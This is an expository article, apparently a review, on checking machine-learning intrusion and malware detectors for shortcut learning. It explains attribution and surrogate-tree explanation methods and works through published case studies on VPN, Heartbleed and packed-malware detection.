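# Using explanations to validate machine-learning systems in security and digital forensics

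## Background: security detectors, shortcuts and checking a model by its explanations

Security software sorts more files and network connections than people could inspect, and much of that sorting now relies on machine learning. A detector is a trained model that labels an input, such as a file or a connection, as malicious or benign, or as one of several types. Digital forensics specialists, who examine devices and recordings for evidence, use similar models, for example to recognise forged images. Many detectors score almost perfectly in tests, but a high score can come from coincidental patterns in the training data that are unrelated to attacks. Explanation methods compute what a model's output depended on, and investigators use them to look for such patterns before anyone relies on the model.

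### How developers train and test a detector

When one machine tries to guess a security camera's password over a network, the data travels in small blocks called packets. Monitoring software groups these packets into a flow and computes its features, the measurable properties that a model receives as input. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, worked with 81 features per flow in a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices. Of these, 55 describe the flow's behaviour: how much data went each way, how long the flow lasted, how large the packets were, and how much time passed between them. The rest include the addresses of the two machines, the port numbers that identify the services in use, and the time of the recording. Some detectors skip computing features and give the model the packets' bytes in sequence, so it has to find its own patterns.

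Researchers can label each flow in the training data because they staged the attacks themselves. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A decision tree, for instance, sorts flows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flow lasted more than two seconds, and training picks the questions that best separate attacks from ordinary traffic. The developers then test the model on flows they held back from training. Recall is the share of attacks the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

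A Windows program goes through the same stages. Its file begins with headers, which hold the information Windows needs to load the program, followed by sections of code and data. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) turned each file into 2,568 numbers without running it. The numbers cover header fields, section sizes, the frequency of each byte value, certain strings of text and details of the digital signature. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a later scan; the team discarded the rest. They trained a detector on 2.6 million files from 52 weeks, most of them Windows programs, and tested it on 606,000 files from the following 12 weeks. It found 94.48% of the malicious files while raising false alarms on 1% of the benign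 ones.

MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020) defines software packing as compressing or encrypting an executable file. The program usually unpacks itself in memory when it starts. Until then, many of the features a detector uses describe the packing tool, and the original program is largely hidden. Malware authors pack programs to escape detection, but software companies also do it to protect their code from copying. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) examined three years of files from a security vendor and found packing in about 75% of the malware and up to half of the benign programs. When they trained a detector on packed malware and unpacked benign programs, it raised many false alarms on packed benign programs. When they packed the malware and the benign programs with different tools, the detector trained on those files sorted them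 by tool, regardless of what the original programs did.

### Why a random split hides a shortcut

Packing was a shortcut for these detectors. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the available data but isn't reliably linked to the property the detector is meant to find. Many shortcuts in security data begin as artefacts, which are traces of how someone collected or built the dataset. In *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) reviewed 30 prominent papers and judged that a fifth contained such false associations. They also trained an Android malware detector on benign apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. The detector apparently learned where an app came from, because the web address play.google.com became one of the five strongest signs of a benign app.

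The dataset that Roy and Minu audited has two artefacts of this kind. In six of its seven attack categories, a single machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows. The experimenters also recorded each category of attack in a separate period, after recording part of the benign traffic on its own. If a developer shuffles all the flows, trains on four fifths and tests on the rest, the attacking machine's address and the dates will appear in both parts. A model that flags everything from that address will then do about as well in the test as in training, and its score will not distinguish it from a model that recognises attacks.

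Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) illustrate shortcut learning with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position and ignored shape. The rearranged pictures are out-of-distribution data, meaning realistic inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Only such data can distinguish a rule based on position from one based on shape, since both give the right answer under the original arrangement.

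The effect can be very large in network traffic. In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested YaTC, a model that classifies encrypted traffic from the bytes of the first five packets of a flow. With a random split of one public dataset, its macro-F1 was 78.3. When the machines that opened connections in the test data were all different from those that did so in the training data, the score was 23.2. Some of that drop may have occurred because unfamiliar machines can also behave in unfamiliar ways. A more controlled experiment with two other models suggests that identifiers such as addresses and ports also contribute. When Yu and colleagues raised the share of source addresses common to training and test data from none to all, accuracy rose by 32 to 33 percentage points. After they masked addresses, ports and similar identifiers, the same change raised accuracy by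 only about 8 points.

A stricter split exposes only artefacts that differ between the training and test data. Roy and Minu kept each recording session entirely in one or the other, and found that the ordinary random split had inflated attack recall by up to 14 points. But sessions of the same attack still came from the same days, so when they added timestamps to the behavioural features, the macro-F1 of one tree-based model rose from 92.58 to 99.28 under the stricter split. That gain would disappear on data from any later date. *EMBER2024* splits its files by date, which deals with this problem but not others. For example, its labelling rule labels a harmless packed program "malicious" in both the training and test data if five antivirus products wrongly flag it.

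So a developer has to suspect an artefact before designing a split that would reveal it. Finding an artefact in the data also doesn't show whether a given model uses it. Although the data had only one attacking machine, removing all host addresses and retraining barely changed the same model's score in Roy and Minu's stricter test (88.36 with them, 88.07 without). Explanations are useful here because they start from the model.

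### What explanations cover, and who reads them

An attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. For the password-guessing flow, it might give a large positive number to the short gaps between packets and a number near zero to the address. A surrogate is a simple, readable model, often a small decision tree, trained to copy a complex model's outputs. Its fidelity is how often its output matches the complex model's.

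An attribution for one flow is a local explanation because it covers a single decision, whereas a surrogate tree for the whole detector is a global one. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, argue that local explanations can mislead an investigator about the model as a whole, depending on which inputs the investigator examines. They built a tool that extracts surrogate trees instead, and used it to find that a near-perfect detector of VPN traffic relied on bytes that reflected how the recordings had been stored. However, a tree small enough to read has to leave out some of the detector's behaviour.

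In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) separate two uses of explanations that researchers often conflate. A model's designer checks whether the model works as intended, usually before deployment, and needs to know what it depends on, including anything that reveals a flaw. An analyst who faces an alert wants to know why this file or connection set it off and what to do next, and may need a quick, readable pointer to suspicious behaviour.

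That requirement is faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how sensible the explanation looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can judge only plausibility, because if they already knew how the model reached its output, they would not need the explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These explanations would help users, who would learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, but the highlights would have no connection with how the model works. Evidence that explanations help analysts therefore does not show that they are fit for checking a model.

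### The validation argument and its assumptions

The case for validating a detector by its explanations has three steps:

1. The explanation reports what the model uses.
2. An expert judges whether that is sensible evidence of an attack.
3. The investigator draws a conclusion about the model's reliability.

Using an explanation to learn what a model relies on assumes that the explanation is faithful. It also assumes that the explanation is reasonably stable, changing little when recomputed for the same input and model. If two runs name different features, neither can be the full account. High fidelity does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. In the stars and moons example, a surrogate that sorted the pictures by shape would agree with the network on practically every picture in the random test set but still give the wrong reason. Generalizing from local explanations also assumes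 that the inputs examined resemble the rest.

To judge an explanation reliably, the expert needs to know both the attack and the dataset. Packing, for example, is more common in malware and looks like reasonable evidence to a malware analyst, but a detector that relies on it will wrongly flag a great deal of legitimate software. An address or a timestamp is easier to recognise as an artefact, though only for someone who knows how the data was recorded. If the detector reads raw bytes, the expert first has to work out what the byte at a given position means.

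The conclusion about reliability assumes that the explanations have covered what matters and that sensible evidence is sufficient, which it may not be. When Roy and Minu restricted their models to behavioural features, which few experts would object to, all four models failed to detect any of the DNS beaconing, a technique in which infected devices contact their controllers through ordinary-looking name lookups. Explanations of those models could still have looked reasonable.

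### Why refuting is easier than confirming

These assumptions matter more when a check finds no shortcut than when it finds one. Jacobs and colleagues state that one demonstrated bias of this sort proves that a model cannot be trusted, while finding none does not show that it can. The claim that a detector is sound covers every pattern it might use on every input it might receive, so a single counterexample disproves it. A search for shortcuts covers only some inputs and usually only the few highest-scoring features, and it catches only the shortcuts that the expert recognises.

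"Unsound" here means that the test score no longer counts as evidence that the model detects what it should. The model may still catch many attacks, and a shortcut for one type of attack may not affect its performance on the others. A suspected shortcut also needs to be confirmed. Jacobs and colleagues treat a surrogate tree that needs only a handful of features as a strong hint of a shortcut, but they note that the task may simply be easy. A search that finds no shortcut is some evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find one if it were there, which is rarely known.

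### Intervention tests

The usual way to confirm a suspicion is an intervention test, in which the investigator changes the evidence highlighted by an explanation and checks whether the model's output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version called erasure. Removing the features ranked highest by the explanation should change the output, and removing those ranked lowest should not.

Aghakhani and colleagues in effect ran an intervention test on commercial products. They took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with a tool that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal. According to their makers, six of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal used machine learning on features of the unexecuted file. At least five of the six flagged 553 of the programs as malicious, although packing had not changed what the programs do.

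Results are harder to interpret when the change produces an input unlike anything in the training data. Yu and colleagues set the address fields to zero in the test data alone, and two models lost 11 to 13 points. When they also zeroed the fields in the training data, the models recovered almost all of the loss. The original drop may therefore have come partly from the models not having seen zeroed addresses in training. It may also have reflected real dependence on the addresses, because retraining produces a different model, which can use other features instead. A third model, on another dataset, remained 47.1 points short even after matched training, which is much stronger evidence that the addresses carried information the model could not get elsewhere.

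A score that stays the same after a field is removed can also be misleading. In one of the datasets that Yu and colleagues studied, the destination address ranked among the five most predictive of 22 fields in eight of twelve runs, yet removing it and retraining did not lower the score, presumably because other fields carried the same information. The source address ranked in the top five in eleven runs, and removing it lowered the score by 22.4 points.

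Jacobs and colleagues advise keeping altered inputs realistic. Investigators who can stage new attacks can avoid artificial inputs. Jacobs and colleagues did this for Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server leak data from its memory. They generated 1,000 new instances with the original tool, changing only the attacker's behaviour so that it closed each connection after the leak. The detector had detected every Heartbleed flow in its ordinary test but missed all 1,000 new ones.

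## How the explanation methods work

Explanation methods give an investigator candidate features to change in an intervention test. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, define the task in a way that fits most of these methods. A detector f receives an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns a score, such as 0.9 for "malicious". The explanation, called an attribution, is a list of numbers r₁, r₂ and so on, one for each feature, positive if the feature counted towards the output and negative if it counted against it.

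Warnecke and colleagues also sort the methods by the access they need to the model. A black-box method only submits inputs and reads the outputs, so an outside auditor can use it on a commercial product. A white-box method also needs the model's internal parameters, which a detector's developers usually have.

With either kind of access, the method has to compare the input with an alternative. For example, a short gap between packets contributes to an alarm only relative to another gap the flow could have had. The methods differ in which alternative they use.

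### LIME and LEMNA: fitting lines around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It is a black-box method that explains one output by fitting a simple model to the detector's behaviour on altered copies of the input. For a flow that a detector has flagged as password guessing, the steps are:

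1. Make several thousand copies of the flow and blank a random selection of features in each.
2. Run the detector on every copy and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the detector's score from the features that each copy kept. Its coefficients are the attribution.

In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

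Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies z. The weight w(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weights fall. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the explanation short. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds to explain an output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 copies. A large image network took about ten minutes.

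"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Blanking works differently for each type of data. Ribeiro and colleagues delete words from a text and grey out patches of an image. For security data, Warnecke and colleagues describe setting features to zero. In an Android app, a zero may mean that the app does not request a certain permission, which is realistic. But a network flow with thousands of packets and a duration of zero is impossible, so a detector's score for it may be uninformative. Setting a feature to zero also changes nothing if it is already zero, so LIME will miss a detector's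 reliance on the absence of a feature.

LIME also assumes that a straight line describes the detector reasonably well near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly curved model may have no faithful linear explanation, and suggest reporting how well the line fits the copies.

LEMNA, a black-box method designed for security models, relaxes this assumption. It blanks random features as LIME does, but fits a mixture of K linear models to the scores:

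f(x) ≈ Σ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ)

Here βₖ holds the coefficients of the kth linear model, πₖ is that model's share of the mixture and εₖ is random noise. Fitting alternates between assigning the copies to the K models and refitting each model to the copies assigned to it. LEMNA then takes the linear model that best matches the detector around the input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

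LEMNA also takes into account the order of features in a sequence. In machine code, several neighbouring bytes often form one instruction, and a detector may respond to the combination. LEMNA therefore limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features (Σ |βⱼ − βⱼ₋₁| ≤ S), which tends to highlight adjacent bytes together. For features in no particular order, such as a list of permissions, the user can set S high enough that the limit has little effect.

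### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

SHAP is based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the score is the payout. Imagine revealing the features to the detector one at a time and noting how much the score changes when feature i arrives. The change depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

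φᵢ = Σ [s! (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features other than i, where s is the number of features in S and d is the total number of features. The fraction with the factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that only this formula gives an additive attribution with three properties. First, the attributions and the baseline score add up to the detector's score. Second, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The third property, consistency, is that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its attribution in the first model is at least as high as in the other.

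Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. With the 81 flow features in Roy and Minu's dataset, the sum for a single feature has more than 10²⁴ terms. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact problem as NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Kernel SHAP, the black-box version, therefore fits a line to a sample of blanked copies, much as LIME does, but with weights that make the coefficients come out as Shapley values. LIME gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, while Kernel SHAP gives the most to copies that keep nearly all the features or hardly any. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. Another version, Tree SHAP, works on tree-based models and uses the structure of the trees.

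Most detectors can't process an input with a missing feature, so SHAP has to supply values for it. Lundberg and Lee define the score of an incomplete input as the average score of all inputs that share its known values. To make this practical, they suggest filling in the missing values as if the features were independent.

The two versions can give different results when a detector relies on a shortcut. Suppose a detector's score is 0.1 + 0.8 × A, where A is 1 if a flow comes from the attacking machine. Another feature, B, is 1 if the flow dates from the hours in which the experimenters staged their attacks. The detector ignores B, but A and B are equal for every flow in the data. If half the flows have A = 1, the average score is 0.5. An attack flow scores 0.9, and SHAP divides the difference of 0.4 between the features. The exact definition gives 0.2 to each, because knowing either one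 reveals the other. The approximation gives the whole 0.4 to A, which correctly reflects that this detector uses only A. But the approximation relies on the detector's scores for flows that combine the attacker's address with hours when no attacks were staged, and the data contains no such flows. A detector that used both features might behave unpredictably on them.

### Gradients and relevance propagation: using the network's internals

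For a neural network, white-box methods can calculate an attribution without fitting another model. The simplest, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to images, takes the derivative of the score with respect to each feature:

rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The derivative of the score with respect to a feature is the rate at which the score would change if the feature changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all features, and the user doesn't have to choose a baseline.

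However, derivatives describe only the effect of very small changes. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. When the feature is 2, the derivative is zero, so the feature appears to have contributed nothing, even though the output depends on nothing else. The output of a detector that is almost certain of an attack may be flat in the same way.

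Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Software averages the derivatives at m evenly spaced points. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) gives the formula for this sum. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, the method usually takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

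"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline with a score near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser. A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero credit, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between the two values. If the baseline is all zeros and a detector flags a program because it has no digital signature, a feature that records the missing signature as 0 will get no credit. Integrated Gradients and simple gradients are also unsuitable for decision trees, whose scores change in steps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

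Layer-wise relevance propagation, by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the score and works backwards through the network. At each neuron k, it divides the neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

R(i ← k) = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i, wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k, and the sum covers all the neurons that feed k. If a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes back 0.6 and 0.2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, all the way back to the features.

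When contributions nearly cancel out, the denominator is close to zero and the relevance values passed back become very large. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same neuron would pass back 24 and −23.2. The ε-rule adds a constant to the denominator so that it can't approach zero, but some relevance is lost at each step. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies this rule to images of tissue, and Warnecke and colleagues chose it for their tests on security models.

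Relevance propagation needs the network's weights and the output of every neuron. It has no explicit baseline, although Lundberg and Lee point out that it amounts to comparing each neuron's output with zero. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that keeping total relevance constant does not determine a unique answer or guarantee a meaningful one. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks with identical outputs for every input may receive different attributions if they are built differently.

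### Trustee: extracting a tree for the whole detector

The methods so far are all local. Trustee, the tool that Jacobs and colleagues built to extract surrogate trees, is a black-box method that also needs a dataset, preferably the training data. Trustee begins by running the detector on the dataset and using the outputs as labels. With the settings that Jacobs and colleagues suggest as a starting point, it then proceeds as follows:

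1. Draw a random sample of 30% of the data.
2. Split the sample in two and train a decision tree on one part to reproduce the detector's outputs.
3. Run the tree on the other part, find the inputs on which it disagrees with the detector, and add them to the data with the detector's outputs as labels.
4. Do this 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune that tree to the ten branches that classify the most inputs.
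6. Repeat the whole process ten times and return the tree that agrees most often with the others.

The inputs added in step 3 become more common in later samples, so later trees are more likely to get them right. For a detector that needed a large tree, this made the tree about 20% smaller and raised fidelity by 2–3%. It made no difference for detectors that needed only small trees.

Trustee selects trees for fidelity because the aim is to reproduce the detector, including its mistakes. If the detector assigns labels, fidelity is the F1 score between the tree's outputs and the detector's. If the detector returns a number, fidelity is R², the share of variation in the detector's scores that the tree reproduces.

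Pruning reduces fidelity somewhat, but an unpruned tree can have thousands of nodes. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the branches outside the top k often reflect quirks of the training data, and that a few large branches are often enough to reveal a shortcut. However, the tool ranks branches by the number of inputs they cover, so pruning can remove a branch that handles a rare attack. The user can choose a larger k and run the tool again, but because of the random sampling, the new tree will usually differ in other ways too.

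The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues left it out and ran Trustee 50 times on one detector, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few had an average agreement with the others of only about 80%. Two trees can give the same output on every input while using different features, so high agreement does not show that the features in the final tree are stable.

### When two shortcuts carry the same information

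Consider an invented detector that uses both of the features from the SHAP example, the attacker's address (A) and the hours of the attacks (B). Its score is

0.1 + 0.8 × max(A, B)

where max means the larger of the two values. An attack flow has A = B = 1 and scores 0.9. A baseline with both features at zero scores 0.1.

The Shapley calculation averages each feature's contribution over the two possible orders, A first or B first. In either order, the first feature adds 0.8, raising the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the second adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets 0.4.

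If an investigator tests the address by setting A to zero, the score stays at 0.9 because B is still 1. Setting only B to zero also leaves it at 0.9. The score falls to 0.1 only when both are zero. Someone who tested one feature at a time might mistakenly conclude that SHAP was wrong or that the detector used neither shortcut. The 0.4 is A's share of the credit and does not predict how the score changes when A alone is removed.

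Lundberg and Lee used a similar case to check whether people divide credit in this way. They told participants about three men who together earned money based on their best individual quiz score. The men got five, four and no questions right, so they earned $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, and the participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. The first man's Shapley value is $3 even though the group would have earned only $1 less without him.

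The other methods give a range of answers for the invented detector:

| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| LIME, if a copy's weight halves with each blanked feature | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| LIME, if the weight falls to a tenth with each blanked feature | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| LEMNA, with two linear models | possibly 0 | possibly 0 |
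| Integrated Gradients | 0 or 0.8 | 0.8 or 0 |

The LIME figures come from fitting a line to the four possible copies, each used once. Only the copy with both features blanked has a low score, and it affects the fit less the more the weights favour copies close to the original. LEMNA can fit all four copies perfectly, with one flat line for the three that score 0.9 and another line for the fourth. The flat line describes the detector around the original flow, and its coefficients are zero, so a better fit can hide both shortcuts.

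The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how the network computes the maximum of A and B. It could use B + max(A − B, 0) or A + max(B − A, 0), which always give the same value. A equals B along the whole path from the baseline to the input, so the second term stays at the point where its slope jumps. Simonyan and colleagues treat the slope there as zero. With that convention, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to B for the first formula and to A for the second. Simple gradients and relevance propagation also credit only one of the two.

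If the tie is broken so that A is 1 and B is 0.9, Integrated Gradients gives A the whole 0.8 and B nothing, whereas the Shapley values are 0.44 for A and 0.36 for B. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar disagreement over the minimum of two features, and they regard the choice between the two answers as "somewhat subjective". The difference matters to an investigator looking for shortcuts, because a developer who saw only A might remove the address and retrain, and the new detector could do just as well in the test by using the hours.

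A more reliable test changes all the features that carry the same information at once. These features are hard to identify because 81 features form 3,240 pairs, and a group may have more than two members. Jacobs and colleagues suggest removing the most important features, which are at the top of the surrogate tree, then retraining the detector, extracting a new tree and repeating the process. If accuracy hardly falls, they take this as a strong sign that the data contains several interchangeable shortcuts, which an analysis of the original features can then confirm.

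### High fidelity with the wrong features

Interchangeable features can also make a surrogate misleading. Suppose a detector uses only the hours, B, and A and B are equal for every flow in the dataset. A tree that splits only on A, whether the flow came from the attacking machine, will match all of the detector's outputs and have perfect fidelity, even on held-out data. An expert who read the tree would conclude that the detector relied on the address, although removing the address would not change the detector's outputs. Trustee's safeguards would not help, because fidelity and agreement both compare outputs.

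A decision tree with three splits matched all the test outputs of the VPN detector that Jacobs and colleagues examined, but overwriting the three bytes the tree tests did not lower the detector's accuracy.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can mislead users about the features a model relies on. They showed that surrogates with less than perfect fidelity can mislead too, if the features users would object to can be reconstructed from the others. To test the effect on people, they wrote a set of rules for bail decisions that used race and gender, then generated a surrogate that had to omit both and include features users considered relevant, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the surrogate than if they saw the actual rules. A tree-building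 algorithm could also replace a feature with a correlated one by accident, since it picks whichever of the two splits the sample slightly better.

When fidelity is high but not perfect, the few outputs that a surrogate gets wrong may matter most. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched the outputs of neural networks that predicted numerical values, but they were less accurate than the networks and sometimes less accurate than a linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogates had missed the behaviour that made the networks better predictors. Similarly, if 1% of flows are attacks, a surrogate tree that labels every flow benign will match a perfect detector on 99% of flows. The tree's F1 score for the attack class would be zero, which would reveal the failure.

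There is some evidence that models agree more closely on their outputs than on which parts of the input they use. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, compared eleven language models on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts. They removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how far each model shifted between yes and no. For each pair of models, they calculated r², which is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one model's results from the other's. The median r² was 0.718 for the models' original leanings towards yes or no, but 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences.

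The higher figure is partly due to both models usually getting the answer right. For one pair, the r² for the original leanings was 0.66 overall, but Chlenski and colleagues found that it was 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was no. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the gap between the two kinds of agreement reversed. Nobody had trained these models to copy each other, so a purpose-built surrogate might do better. The test also removed only one sentence at a time. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may have no effect on a model that relies on that fact.

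## Investigations of network-traffic classifiers

Jacobs and colleagues, who developed Trustee, tested it on seven published models with public code and data. They reproduced each model's published score, extracted a surrogate tree, and searched the original recordings to find out what the features in the tree represented. In the four cases they describe in detail, a near-perfect score depended on how the traffic had been staged or stored. The trees helped them discover this each time, but in two of the cases the model depended on more than the tree showed.

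### VPN traffic without Ethernet headers

A virtual private network, or VPN, carries a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. In 2017, Wang, Zhu and colleagues published a neural network that labels traffic as VPN or non-VPN. It reads the first 784 bytes of a recorded session and treats each byte as a feature. Its precision and recall were at least 99.9% for both classes on ISCXVPN2016, a public dataset of application traffic recorded with and without a VPN.

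The tree that Trustee extracted has only three splits, on bytes 49, 43 and 47, and it reproduced every output of the network on the test data. Jacobs and colleagues then looked at what these bytes contain. Each sample starts with 40 bytes added by the recording software. In the non-VPN samples, an Ethernet header comes next, with the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending machines. About 90% of the VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so they go straight on to the IP header. The same position therefore means different things in the two classes:

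| Byte | With an Ethernet header (all non-VPN samples) | Without one (about 90% of VPN samples) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Part of the receiver's hardware address | Part of the packet's length |
| 47 | Part of the sender's hardware address | Position of a fragment within a split packet |
| 49 | Part of the sender's hardware address | Protocol number |

The tree separates VPN from non-VPN traffic using differences that have nothing to do with VPNs. Its first split tests whether byte 49 is 17 or less. In the VPN samples, this byte holds the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP, so nearly all of them meet the condition. In non-VPN samples, the byte comes from a hardware address and is usually higher. Two machines had addresses with 13 and 2 in that position, which also meet the condition, and the tree uses byte 43 to pick out their traffic.

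To test the tree, Jacobs and colleagues overwrote the three bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of non-VPN samples. A model that followed the tree's rules would then have mislabelled all the VPN traffic. They measured the effect with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 1 if the model makes no errors and low if either precision or recall is low. The figures below are averages over the two classes.

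| Bytes overwritten | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The network needed something in the first 128 bytes, about a sixth of the input, but not the three bytes in the tree, even though the tree matched all its outputs. After Jacobs and colleagues randomised those 128 bytes, average recall was 0.555, which they compare to flipping a coin. The F1 score was lower than a coin flip would give, probably because the network put nearly every sample in the same class.

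The tree therefore identified the right region but the wrong bytes. Many bytes differ between the two storage formats, and the network could use any of them as a shortcut. Byte 23 is one candidate, because the recording software uses it to note the format. In the two samples that Jacobs and colleagues print, it is 1 with an Ethernet header and 101 without one. An investigator who had altered only the three bytes the tree used might have concluded that the network was sound.

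The larger test is harder to interpret because randomising 128 bytes also destroys legitimate information, such as packet lengths, and produces inputs unlike any real recording. The fall in F1 alone therefore does not prove that the network relied on the storage format, but the misaligned headers visible in the data also support that conclusion.

### Heartbleed and connections left open

CIC-IDS-2017 is a public dataset of ordinary traffic and 13 kinds of staged attack, with 78 computed features per flow. Several teams have reported precision and recall above 99% on it. Jacobs and colleagues got similar results with a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees.

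In Heartbleed, one of the attacks in the dataset, the attacker sends a server a short message, claims that it is much longer, and asks for it back. A vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with whatever is in its memory, which may include passwords. The quarter of the dataset used for testing had about 680,000 flows from one type of flooding attack and only three from Heartbleed, so a perfect score for Heartbleed meant three correct answers. Jacobs and colleagues repeated the rare examples in the training data so that all classes had equal weight.

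The full surrogate tree had 899 nodes. After Trustee pruned it to three branches, the first split was on the size of the largest packet from the server, and packets above about 12,000 bytes indicated Heartbleed. This one feature separated all the Heartbleed flows from the rest. A security expert could easily accept it, because the attack works by making the server send oversized replies. The next splits were less convincing because they identified password guessing against FTP and SSH by the usual port numbers of those services.

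After removing the packet-size feature, Jacobs and colleagues found that the next most important feature, the total time between the server's packets, separated Heartbleed almost as well. Both features had high values because the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection between messages.

The 1,000 new attacks, in which the attacker closed the connection after each leak, had much shorter total times, but their largest packets were about as big as before. Based on the first split in the tree, the forest should still have detected them, but it missed every one. It did not flag large replies without other signs of a long connection. An expert who approved the detector because its main feature looked sensible would have approved one that an attacker could evade by closing the connection early. The test doesn't show which of the other features caused the misses, since closing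 a connection early changes several of them.

### nPrintML and the layout of the test network

Holland, Schmitt and colleagues published nPrintML in 2021 as a way to avoid choosing features by hand. It turns every bit of a packet's headers into a feature, with a value of 1 or 0, or −1 if the packet has no such bit. The first five packets of each flow give 4,480 features. nPrintML then selects and trains a model automatically. The model for CIC-IDS-2017 had an F1 score of 0.999.

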